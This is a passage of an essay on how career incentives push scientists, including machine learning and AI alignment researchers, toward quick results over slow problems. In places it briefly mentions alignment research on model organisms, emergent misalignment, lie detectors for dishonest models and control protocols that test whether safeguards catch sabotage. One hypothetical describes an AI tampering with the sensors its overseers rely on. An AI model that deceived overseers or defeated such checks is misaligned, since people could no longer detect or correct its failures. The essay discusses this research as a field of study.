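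It is also unclear who counts as the middle. Someone with a first major grant ranks low among grant holders but above the many scientists who have never won one. Unless researchers define the middle in advance, they could make almost any pattern fit the hypothesis. The argument also assumes that people at the bottom have little hope of acceptance. Most doctoral students and junior researchers do hope to join the profession, so they may conform as much as anyone in the middle. The freedom that the hypothesis predicts at the bottom seems more likely among people who do not want a scientific career, such as amateurs with another source of income.

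### What eminent scientists do with their freedom

Eminent scientists can pursue slow goals more easily than junior scientists can. They already have the recognition that a long project might keep a junior scientist from earning, and reviewers are more likely to trust them. Some evidence suggests that they use this freedom to change direction. Jin and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that prizewinners tend to move to new topics, including one of winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. But a new topic is not necessarily a slow one, and a mathematician may change topics simply to enjoy learning something different.

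Other pressures keep eminent scientists working on what made them famous. Their students are trained in its methods, their equipment is built for it, and their reputation brings them quick credit for adding to it. In an earlier version of their study, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their positions "a bit too long". The evidence is that the subfields that grew most after a star died were those where the star's work had been losing momentum.

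This evidence may not distinguish a scientist who clings to a worn-out approach from one who is halfway through a slow, 20-year problem, since both could have spent many years in one subfield and recently published fewer notable papers. The growth after a star's death suggests that newcomers had something to add, but it does not show that the star should have moved on. Azoulay and colleagues also did not measure how often living stars took up new questions.

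High status therefore probably frees scientists to pursue slow goals more than it prevents them, but it gives them no particular reason to do so. It may restrict other scientists more. Of the studies described here, only those of prizes and of deaths tracked which topics scientists entered, and in both, many scientists seem to have considered which topics eminent scientists worked on. The studies of Dutch grants and of the finance paper looked at how funders and reviewers responded to people's work, and the Japanese study measured how novel the results were. None of the studies recorded how long researchers expected to wait for an answer.

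Even when an eminent scientist takes up a slow goal, the rest of the laboratory may not be able to wait as long. A famous professor can spend ten years on one problem, but a doctoral student who joins the project will need a thesis and a job long before it ends. If they succeed together, the Matthew effect implies that colleagues will give most of the credit to the professor.

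## Rewards for quick results in machine learning

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences. Three of the largest, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, usually take submissions in September, January and May, and announce decisions three or four months later. Researchers can then revise a rejected paper and send it to the next conference. An assistant professor who starts in August will have eight of these deadlines before a review in the spring of the third year.

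Reviewers also have a lot to read after each deadline. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and 76,139 reviews of them, about four per paper.

A higher benchmark score is easy for busy reviewers to assess. Suppose the best published program labels 90 per cent of a benchmark's images correctly and a new one labels 91 per cent. The researchers can report this improvement in one row of a table, and reviewers do not have to ask whether the problem matters, because dozens of earlier papers used the same benchmark.

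Many benchmarks have a leaderboard, a public ranking of models. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) distinguishes static leaderboards, which score models on a fixed set of questions, from arenas, where people vote on the models' answers. Shared tests help researchers find out quickly whether an idea works, and they let rival groups compare results and concentrate on the same problem. But rewording the questions slightly, or removing a tiny share of the votes, can change which model comes first. A one-point gain may therefore be publishable without being much of an advance.

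### What reviewers expect

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight researchers (five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdocs), whom they found through the University of Waterloo's computer science department and personal contacts. The three who worked on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, all said reviewers expect authors to compare their methods with the best existing models. One called this "a tradition". The two who studied how people interact with computers could publish work that used older models. The two in systems and privacy said their fields look for theoretical guarantees, such as a proven limit on how much private data a system can leak.

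Requiring a paper to compare its results with the best score is less demanding than requiring it to beat that score, although a paper that loses the comparison is presumably harder to publish. All eight interviewees were sceptical of leaderboards, and seven knew that companies can tune their models to a fixed benchmark. The language researchers therefore seem to make these comparisons because reviewers want them, not because they trust the rankings. One researcher avoided crowded benchmarks and looked for small areas where leading models did badly, much as some of Kitcher's chemists abandon the crowded method.

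The study included only one to three people from each subfield, so it cannot show how common these pressures are. The contrast may also come from the subject matter, since people who develop language models have more reason to compare them than people who use one as a tool. Still, the privacy researchers show that computer scientists can publish without aiming for a high score. The theorist might do better with reviewers in that field, but would still need a finished proof.

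Fieldwork is hard to fit into the conference cycle. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers between March and August 2025 about projects that use AI to help poor or neglected communities, such as homeless people and subsistence farmers. These projects often need a long partnership with a charity or hospital, followed by months of engineering to get a system into use. One interviewee said a doctoral student could spend those months with no clear route to a paper while their peers published "like 3 papers a year".

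Another interviewee, early in their career, had to "smuggle" fieldwork into AI conferences by writing a paper about a new method and presenting the fieldwork as an application of it. They put a lot of effort into method improvements that were of little use. One of the study's authors had added trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers. These researchers kept their slow goals, but the extra work they did to get published presumably made those goals take even longer.

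Several conferences now have special tracks for this kind of work, and Majumdar and colleagues used them to find interviewees. The tracks give researchers somewhere to publish, but they do not shorten the fieldwork. The interviews leave out anyone who had already left the area because of the pressure, and most interviewees worked at universities in richer countries. Publishing is also just one of several obstacles. Majumdar and colleagues cite an estimate that 72 per cent of such projects never get beyond research and development, but many of these may have stalled because of problems at the partner organisation.

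### Attack and defence in AI security

Security researchers often need much longer to show that a repair to an AI system works than to show that the system fails. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that, as a result, the field rewards attacks too much. Researchers can publish an attack that breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions. A defence has to work on many models, and against attackers who know about it, without making the system much slower or less accurate. Somebody may still break it after publication. Some defences also require new hardware or changes to a company's products, which a university laboratory is poorly placed to make.

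Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research and found 644 attacks and 518 defences, or 1.24 attacks per defence. Zhang could calculate the same ratio for 15 of a further 21 surveys, where it averaged 2.15.

The first ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included. By Zhang's figures, the 16 reviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, or 1.4 to one, counting a paper once for each review that cites it. One review, on attacks by people who cannot see inside the model, supplies 172 of the attacks and only five of the defences. The ratio falls to 1.1 without that review and rises to 1.9 without another, on defences with mathematical guarantees.

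The imbalance also varies by conference. Security conferences and journals published 189 of the attacks and 90 of the defences, while AI conferences and journals published 332 of the attacks and 297 of the defences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defences than attacks, but CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, had more than four times as many attacks as defences. These are all large annual conferences, so a fast publication cycle cannot explain the imbalance by itself. Reviewers' expectations in each community probably matter too.

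Counts of published papers also cannot show that reviewers favour attack papers. Researchers may submit more of them, and Zhang points out that companies often keep their defences secret. Researchers in a young field may need to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, though Zhang doubts that this excuses the imbalance in areas where attacks have been catalogued for years. The data cover only what the reviews cite, so may miss much of the work on safety and alignment. Comparing acceptance rates for attack and defence papers of similar quality would be a better test of whether reviewers favour attacks.

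Defence may also be the slower goal, because people trust a defence only after repeated attacks on it have failed. Zhang did not measure that delay.

### AI tools and the number of papers

A slow project competes with the other papers a researcher could publish in the same time, and AI tools can increase the number of those papers. In the largest study of these tools' effects, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural science fields, including biology, medicine and physics. They used a language model to classify titles and abstracts, and identified 310,957 papers that used AI in the research.

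Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it could expect to lead their first project after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

Hao and colleagues also measured the breadth of the research. They used a computer to represent each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In samples of AI papers, the distance from the centre to the farthest paper was 4.6 per cent shorter than in samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Researchers who used AI seemed to gather in areas with plenty of data.

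The evidence that AI narrows science is weaker than the evidence about careers. The difference in breadth is small, and it comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Fewer than 1 per cent of the papers used AI, so science as a whole may cover as many topics as ever. The career advantage is large, but productive or well-funded scientists may have been the first to adopt AI. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, though they accept that they cannot fully establish its cause. They left out computer science and mathematics, and most of the AI in their data was older software for finding patterns in measurements or images, not chatbots.

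AI can also draw scientists towards neglected subjects by supplying data they lacked. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its predictions became available, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Hill and Stein found no sign yet of a similar shift in early drug development.

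Newer tools can also write text and run analyses, and researchers now submit far more papers to arXiv, a free server where they can post work before peer review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) explains the decision in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. People could once produce papers only so fast, and volunteer moderators restrained the few who went well beyond that limit. AI has put the limit in doubt, and September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice for authors who use AI.

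闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while those to other categories roughly doubled. arXiv had also complained of "salami papers", slices of a single study submitted separately.

The cap does little to make slow goals more attractive. It still allows 24 papers a year, eight times the output that Majumdar's interviewee attributed to fellow students. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), although one month is too short to judge the policy. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to moderators'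 available time, when a scientist with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days instead of months.

### How authors and reviewers adapt to each other

More submissions leave less time for each review, and hurried reviewers may favour papers that are easy to produce. Liu and colleagues model how authors and reviewers could worsen each other's behaviour. In the model, authors choose between exploratory research and easier work meant mainly to get accepted, while reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and relying on quick signs of quality. In the main numerical example, acceptance is worth 1 unit to the author, and producing the paper subtracts 0.2 units if it is exploratory and 0.1 if it is the easier kind.

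| Type of paper | Chance of acceptance with careful review | Author's average gain | Chance of acceptance with quick review | Author's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 65% | 0.45 | 45% | 0.25 |
| Cheap | 45% | 0.35 | 65% | 0.55 |

Authors do better with quick papers once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. Reviewers prefer quick reviews once more than half of authors write quick papers, because their workload has grown. The community therefore tends to settle into either exploratory research with careful review or quick research with quick review, depending on where it starts, even under the same rules. Reviewers accept 65 per cent of papers in both cases. But if a quick paper has 60 per cent of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the second community gets 40 per cent less value from the papers it accepts, and its publication count does not show the loss.

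Faster writing can give authors a reason to switch from exploratory papers to quick ones even if every reviewer is careful. If an author can produce two quick papers in the time that one exploratory paper takes, the quick papers bring an average gain of 0.70 under careful review, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory one.

Liu and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast what will happen at any conference. If papers that take less work were worth 20 per cent more to science than exploratory ones, the community with quick reviews would be the better one. They cite some evidence that automated reviewing could disadvantage unusual work. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, people were more likely to select the proposals that human raters considered more novel, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was not. Newer models may judge differently. Liu and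 colleagues' model does not include delay, so it applies to slow goals only if, like exploratory work, they take more work and are hard to recognise.

### Which waits AI can shorten

AI's effect on slow goals depends on whether it speeds up work on them as much as it speeds up the quick projects they compete with. None of these studies compared problems that have checkable answers with conceptual problems, so any conclusion about this is an inference.

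A researcher has to wait for a result and then for someone to check it. AI can shorten both waits when a computer can do the checking. A program can try thousands of changes to a model and keep those that raise its score, or generate possible proofs and check every step. AI might greatly speed up work on the theorist's ten-year question if the main task is finding a proof, but it might help less if the hard part is deciding what would count as an explanation.

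Conceptual research, in Carlsmith's sense, has no such check. An AI system can produce an argument about the dangers of future systems and ten objections to it in minutes, but people still have to decide which are right. Liu and colleagues propose rewarding researchers for testing published claims, but they accept that many conceptual claims have no test that could settle them soon, so experts would still have to assess them. AI may help more by making new experiments possible, as it has for some ideas about deceptive systems.

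Some slow goals depend on events that AI cannot speed up. AI could save a doctoral student months of engineering on a system to prevent evictions, but the student would still have to wait to see whether tenants kept their homes.

A variation on the earlier invented example shows how uneven progress could change a researcher's choice. The researcher has a review in year three and can either complete one quick project a year or spend the whole time on a slow question, with the same chances of success as before. Suppose AI makes some of this work four times as fast.

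| Work that AI speeds up | Average number of quick results by year three | Chance of answering the slow question by year three | Quick results the slow answer must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 36% | 5 |
| Both kinds | 7.2 | 83% | 9 |
| Quick projects only | 7.2 | 36% | 20 |
| The slow question only | 1.8 | 83% | 2 |

If the committee counts results, the slow question becomes less attractive even when AI speeds up everything equally, because the researcher can answer it only once but can keep starting new quick projects. Conceptual questions may be closer to the third row, where the answer has to be worth 20 quick results. A committee that cared mainly about the slow question would see the theorist as a fairly safe hire if AI could speed up the proof this much.

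Quick results may also lose value. If anyone with an AI system can raise a benchmark score in an afternoon, committees may stop giving much credit for it, and researchers would gain more by working on questions that AI cannot settle. Committees would still need to judge the answers. If they had no time to read the work and relied on reputation instead, the change would mostly help conceptual researchers who were already well known.

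## What alignment researchers work on and why

Many alignment researchers work for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They depend less on conference reviewers than academics do, but their employers have products to sell. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined how each kind of safety research could help these companies' business. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024 and that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, and sorted each into the one category that fitted it best. The collection is somewhat broader than alignment because it includes research on protection against people who want to use AI to do harm.

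| Research area | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate the numbers inside a network into ideas that people can understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Prevent failures in unusual situations or under attack | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
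| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce any tendency of AI systems to acquire power | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | Make a model's statements match the information it has learned | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Develop new kinds of AI that people have strong reasons to trust in advance | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build models with a deliberate fault in order to study it | 1 | 1% |
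| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Prevent harm from a model even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The first four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Companies may still have worked on the areas with no papers, because the count leaves out some research. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites, and searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They missed Melting Pot, for example, a set of tests that DeepMind had built to see how well AI systems cooperate. Companies also keep some research secret, especially on robustness, because attackers could learn from it.

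### What a company gains from safety research

An AI company may pay for safety research to improve its reputation, comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Delaney and colleagues judged each research area against these three incentives, and training on human feedback did well on all three. In the usual method, people rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. The resulting chatbot is less likely to offend users, which protects the company's reputation. It is also less likely to produce hate speech or advice on committing crimes, which regulators may forbid. Usefulness improves most, because a model without this training tends to continue the user's text instead of answering.

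Research on human feedback also includes slower work, such as debate, in which two copies of an AI system criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. This might help the judge assess answers that are too hard to check alone. Delaney and colleagues thought debate was too undeveloped to help current products, and they expected companies to prefer techniques with quicker and surer returns. The 31 papers on human feedback may therefore include few on the questions that take longest to answer.

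Safety by design rated poorly on all three incentives. It gets little public attention, regulators cannot easily demand it, and it is unlikely to improve the next product. In one branch, researchers try to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below a set limit. In another, called agent foundations, they try to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to guide the design of safe systems. Delaney and colleagues describe the whole area as a set of speculative, long-term bets.

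People may neglect such work because it takes too long, as well as because it lacks commercial value. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had long supported agent foundations, also moved away from it. Delaney and colleagues report that the institute had come to doubt that the work would produce significant results in time. A researcher who expects very powerful AI within a few years may drop a ten-year question for the same reason, without any pressure from an employer.

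Interpretability fits the three incentives less well. It made up nearly a quarter of the papers, although most customers never notice it and it improves products only indirectly. It still attracts technical recruits, and several governments have considered rules that would require companies to explain AI decisions. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the papers may also reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which they credit with 12 of the 17 they counted. Their final count is 19, probably because they later added papers that a programming error had left out. They excluded companies' values from the analysis because they could not tell how a general wish to reduce risk would affect the choice between research areas.

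### Testing the forecast

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would gain little further incentive to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to the end of November 2025, allows a rough test of that prediction.

The forecast was least accurate about model organisms. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to avoid them because a deliberately flawed model could alarm the public, encourage regulation and make negligence easier to prove in court. They said Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the method, might continue anyway, and it did. Arb Research lists an Anthropic study that tested lie detectors on a range of dishonest models. More surprisingly, OpenAI published research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour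 makes it behave badly in many other ways. Arb Research found 17 works on this subject from companies and other groups.

The publications fit two explanations. Companies may have found this research more useful than Delaney and colleagues expected, since a customer who retrains a model for a narrow purpose could cause the same fault by accident. Or the companies' researchers may have cared enough about the risk to do the work without a commercial reason.

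The forecast for multi-agent safety was closer. Arb Research divides the work on aligning several AI systems into theory and tools, lists 12 works under each, and estimates that 10 to 15 people work full-time on each. It names DeepMind as a funder of both, and DeepMind researchers wrote some of the papers. But none of the 14 works it lists as DeepMind's main safety output focuses on interactions between AI systems.

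Companies also showed little interest in safety by design. Arb Research lists five works on AI systems with mathematical guarantees. The funders it names are charities and public bodies, including a British government agency with a programme for such research, and none is an AI company.

Delaney and colleagues made a good prediction about control. They had found no company papers on it, but expected companies to do more if outsiders showed that the approach was promising. By late 2025, Arb Research listed 22 works on control from inside and outside the companies, and named Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI among the organisations involved. Control is commercially attractive because it might let a company use a powerful model without first proving that the model is aligned.

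Researchers can study both control and model organisms by experimenting on existing models. They can build a flawed model, or instruct one to attempt sabotage, and see whether a safeguard catches it. Researchers have fewer ways to test safety by design early, because much of it concerns kinds of AI that nobody has built. Quick feedback may therefore explain the growth of model organisms better than the three corporate incentives do, though four areas are too few to be sure.

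### The distribution of work in 2025

Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on what it calls iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's training to improve its outputs. Most of them are in the companies' product-training teams. The eight programmes of theoretical research for which it gives staff estimates employ between 14 and 73 people in total, and none has more than ten.

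The publications are less lopsided than the staff estimates. The review lists 183 works under its headings for evaluations, which include deliberate attempts to make current models misbehave, and 65 under its headings for theory. These totals are approximate because some works appear more than once. Theorists seem to produce more public work than their estimated numbers would suggest, perhaps because much of what product-training teams do never becomes a paper.

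The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they admit that they mostly capture legible work on legible problems, meaning problems someone can already write a paper about. The review could easily miss a theorist three years into a ten-year question. It also contains mistakes. A commenter from AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, pointed out that the titles listed for three of the company's works did not exist, although the links led to real works.

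AI companies devote a larger share of their papers than of their staff to safety. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of the workforce at each of five large AI companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. After adjusting for shared authorship, it finds that safety and reliability were the subject of 255 of 1,272 company papers (20 per cent) and 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14 per cent).

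Within safety and reliability, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, both of which were growing quickly. They published little about risks that appear after a system's release, though they are well placed to observe them. These counts use different categories from those of Delaney and colleagues and of Arb Research, so the three cannot be compared to show how any area's share changed from year to year.

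### What researchers say they believe

AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers in spring 2024. It recruited nearly all respondents through the discussion site LessWrong and offered a $40 charity donation for each eligible response. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the answers of about 125 people in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Most were under 30, about 40 per cent had spent at least two years in the field, and 18 per cent helped lead an alignment organisation.

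Respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They also doubted that existing programmes covered the range of plausible approaches. They rated evaluations and interpretability highest among research directions, followed by practical work on training and correcting models, and then by plans to have AI systems solve alignment themselves. They rated theory lowest, including attempts to design provably safe systems.

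These answers are consistent. Someone can think evaluations are the best option available and still expect them to fall short. Respondents may also want more variety in the field without thinking any particular neglected approach is very promising.

Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because these areas offer measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. This is a guess about motives, and respondents would have given the same ratings if they thought these areas were more likely to work. The survey invited people to write what the field neglects and why, but Berg and colleagues do not report how many blamed prestige or the need for quick results. Their company also has an interest in the answer, since they say the neglected approaches it pursues would mostly fall under theory.

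Some of the survey's other results count against personal impatience as the cause. Respondents chose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later, and more than 70 per cent were very willing to wait. The less patient ones were slightly keener on theory (a correlation of 0.19), the reverse of what we would expect if impatience were the cause. But the correlation accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in their views, and Berg and colleagues looked at many possible relationships, so it could easily be due to chance. Patient people may also choose quick projects if their employers want results quickly.

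Most survey respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. A researcher who thinks there is time for a slow project may therefore expect others to see it as a waste. The survey did not test whether these beliefs about colleagues change what people work on.

For its 2025 *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate research areas for importance and tractability (roughly, how easy it would be to make progress). Each specialist rated only some of the 105 areas. Six of the ten most promising approaches involved testing for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or deception. Every area of multi-agent research ranked in the top 30.

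A ranking that rewards tractability may put slow goals at a disadvantage. Specialists thought that preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and securing the supply chains behind AI systems were important but difficult. IAPS says such areas need more time and research. If raters counted a long wait as a sign of low tractability, an important ten-year question could rank below a less important two-year one. That would suit a funder with a two-year budget, and IAPS recommends capability tests, tools for supervising AI and multi-agent monitoring to funders who want results within two years.

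### Inferring motives from counts and surveys

A paper is counted only if a researcher chose the subject and their employer supported the work and allowed its publication. A large number of papers on evaluations could therefore mean that researchers believe in evaluations, that managers ask for them or that the results are easy to publish. Counts can still show that an explanation is incomplete. For example, the growth of research on model organisms is evidence against the view that the three corporate incentives decide everything.

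Citations have a similar limitation. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) discusses a citation study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers trying to prevent an AI takeover mostly cite one another, as do researchers concerned with AI's social judgement. This is good evidence of two fairly separate communities, but it cannot show whether their aims conflict, or whether people joined a community for its ideas, its jobs or its friendships.

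Surveys record beliefs, but beliefs and careers influence each other. Someone may study interpretability because it seems promising, or come to think it promising after studying it for three years. Cases where opinion and output differ are the most informative. IAPS's specialists ranked multi-agent research highly, yet the companies publish little of it. Delaney and colleagues plausibly suggest that no company has much to gain by preventing harm that several companies' systems cause together, because nobody knows which company to blame. But the specialists and the companies' researchers are different people and may simply disagree.

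The surveys by AE Studio and IAPS each recorded opinions only once. Following the same researchers as their circumstances change would provide better evidence. If people who moved from a company to a secure academic post usually took up slower questions, their old employers had probably kept them from doing so earlier.

### Jobs and fellowships

The supply of jobs can shape a field even if nobody tells researchers what to study. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". If that is right, a company influences its research mainly through the people it hires. Arb Research estimates that a newcomer who learns to improve models through training can apply to teams with more than 500 people in total, while the theoretical programmes for which it gives estimates have 73 at most. A student who expects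 to need a job in three years has good reason to consider this, and those who ignore it are more likely to leave the field.

Company jobs also bring money and prestige. The leading AI companies grew two- to threefold each year after 2022, according to Ryan Kidd, who helped build MATS, a fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Kidd's November 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders* started a long argument with readers about how the field selects people. One critic wrote that machine learning jobs in industry are now among the best-paid and most prestigious in the world, so they attract the most applicants and influence training programmes the most.

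Fellowships have become much harder to get. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3 per cent in the summer of 2025. In the 2025 round, it accepted about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage of the application. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in 2022 but only 27 per cent for its winter 2026 programme. Kidd says that mentor applications are growing by 50 per cent a year, while the number of researchers in the field is growing by 25 per cent.

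An applicant competing with 22 others has a reason to present something finished, such as a paper or a working experiment. The choice of mentors probably affects slow goals more than this competition does, because fellows mostly work on their mentors' subjects. Kidd says MATS has moved from theoretical towards empirical mentors and research programmes, and that its fellows now spend much more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they did three years earlier. The kind of selection that Smaldino and McElreath describe could lead a fellowship with mostly empirical mentors to produce mostly empirical researchers, even if every applicant was open to theory.

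Kidd welcomes the change and reports that fellows' technical ability has improved, judging by mentors' ratings, later jobs and scores on a coding test. One critic replied that ratings would rise anyway if more of the mentors wanted only machine learning skill. Another thought that MATS had replaced mentors who worked on real problems with mentors who worked on easy ones. Neither side gave figures on what former fellows went on to study, though these would show more about the programme's effect on research goals than test scores do.

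### Status within the field

Kidd mainly argues that the field gives too little status to people who found organisations or train others. He says research jobs bring more respect, better pay and easier access to advisers, so talented people become researchers when they could do more good by building an institution. He attributes this to the field's early members, many of whom were academics or technology workers who admired original ideas. As evidence, he notes that when a popular careers podcast interviews founders of AI safety organisations, it almost always chooses those who also lead research.

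Kidd admits he has "less substantiation than I'd like", and he builds such organisations himself, so he would benefit if readers agreed. He gives no figures on pay. One reader objected that the field's best-known founders started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, and that these people have plenty of status. Kidd meant founders of non-profit research groups, training programmes and smaller companies, so he and the reader were partly arguing about different people.

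Some respondents to AE Studio's survey had a different complaint about status. They described a small, insular community in which a few leading thinkers had too much influence, and they worried that it rewarded good communication more than real progress. They also said the field lacked objective measures of a project's impact. Berg and colleagues used a language model to summarise these written comments, and they do not say how many respondents raised each point.

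If Kidd is right about founders, slow goals that need a team will be neglected most, because someone like Kitcher's laboratory director has to bring the team together. But more founders would not necessarily mean more slow research. One of Kidd's critics predicted that young people encouraged to start an AI safety organisation would usually end up making training environments to sell to the large AI companies. Those companies can pay for a training environment as soon as it works, whereas research on a question that nobody can yet test has no obvious customer.

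## The dispute over slow problems and fast feedback in alignment research

Some alignment researchers think their field has filled with people working on the wrong questions. The best-known statement of this view is John Wentworth's December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*. It begins with a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are making the same mistake and tries to explain why.

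### Who stays and who leaves

Wentworth starts with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot easily check. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is making no progress and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress and carries on. Funders can't easily tell whether Bob's work makes humanity safer, but they can see that he has produced something, so they keep paying him. If Alice had stayed, they might have noticed she had no results and stopped paying her.

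An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year 60 per cent of those on the hard problem leave, compared with 10 per cent of those on the easy one. After three years, three people remain on the hard problem and 36 on the easy one. These numbers would be the same however important the hard problem was, so a problem's popularity is weak evidence of its importance. In O'Connor's model of selection, risky work could survive because a rare large success let a laboratory found others, but Alice leaves before she has had any success.

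Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because newcomers also tend to avoid hard questions from the start. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. People would then see nothing wrong, so they couldn't learn from the system's failures or train it to do better. Carol wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but she can't think of anywhere to begin, and within seconds she goes back to something easier.

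Carol then finds a reason for her choice, which may be that she is making useful partial progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems and those systems can solve the harder problems themselves. Wentworth thinks most people in her position never consider the question, because everyone around them treats their work as useful.

A company can select ideas in a similar way. An executive who wants to be first to build AGI but also needs a safety plan will prefer an expert whose views allow the company to go ahead, even if a more pessimistic expert has better arguments.

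All this could explain why a field neglects a vital problem, but it does not show that alignment researchers are neglecting one. Wentworth says he assumes they are, and he refers readers to earlier essays because answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He also accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, since the selection argument does not rule this out.

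### Tractability, poor work and motives

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, argued in a review of *The Field of AI Alignment* that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for tractable problems. Kwa accepts that streetlighting sometimes happens, but choosing the most important problem achieves nothing if the researcher can't make progress on it. Wentworth says Alice was right to think she was making no progress. He differs from Kwa mainly in believing that other people could do better on her problem.

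The joke works because the drunk knows where he lost his keys. Suppose instead he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance they are under the lamp and a 70 per cent chance they are in the park. An hour's careful search would have a 90 per cent chance of finding them if they were under the lamp, but only a 5 per cent chance if they were in the dark park. He should start under the lamp, where his chance of finding them in the first hour is 27 per cent, against 3.5 per cent in the park. If he finds nothing, the chance that they are under the lamp falls to about 4 per cent, and he should move to the park, where another hour's search is now slightly more likely to find them.

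Alignment theorists disagree about what the core problems are. Paul Christiano, one of the field's leading theorists, once listed 27 disagreements with another, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kwa infers that most people's picture of the problem must be wrong, so someone who ignores the easy questions may spend years on a hard one that is irrelevant. Kwa guesses that alignment researchers have lost as much by persisting with unproductive ideas as by choosing problems because they are easy.

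The researcher Leo Gao objected that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. He thought at least 90 per cent of the papers at a large machine learning conference were useless for building AGI, yet AI systems were improving very quickly. Wentworth answered that in alignment, both the average work and the most popular work are poor. Gao replied that popularity had been a bad guide to quality in AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and some of the papers that later proved most important got little attention at first.

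Gao's comparison is only partly reassuring. When researchers made language models larger, anyone could see that the models had improved, so it was clear that the approach worked, whatever academics thought of it. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a safeguard will work on a much more capable system. Good alignment research may well exist among the bad, but other researchers could struggle to tell which work to build on.

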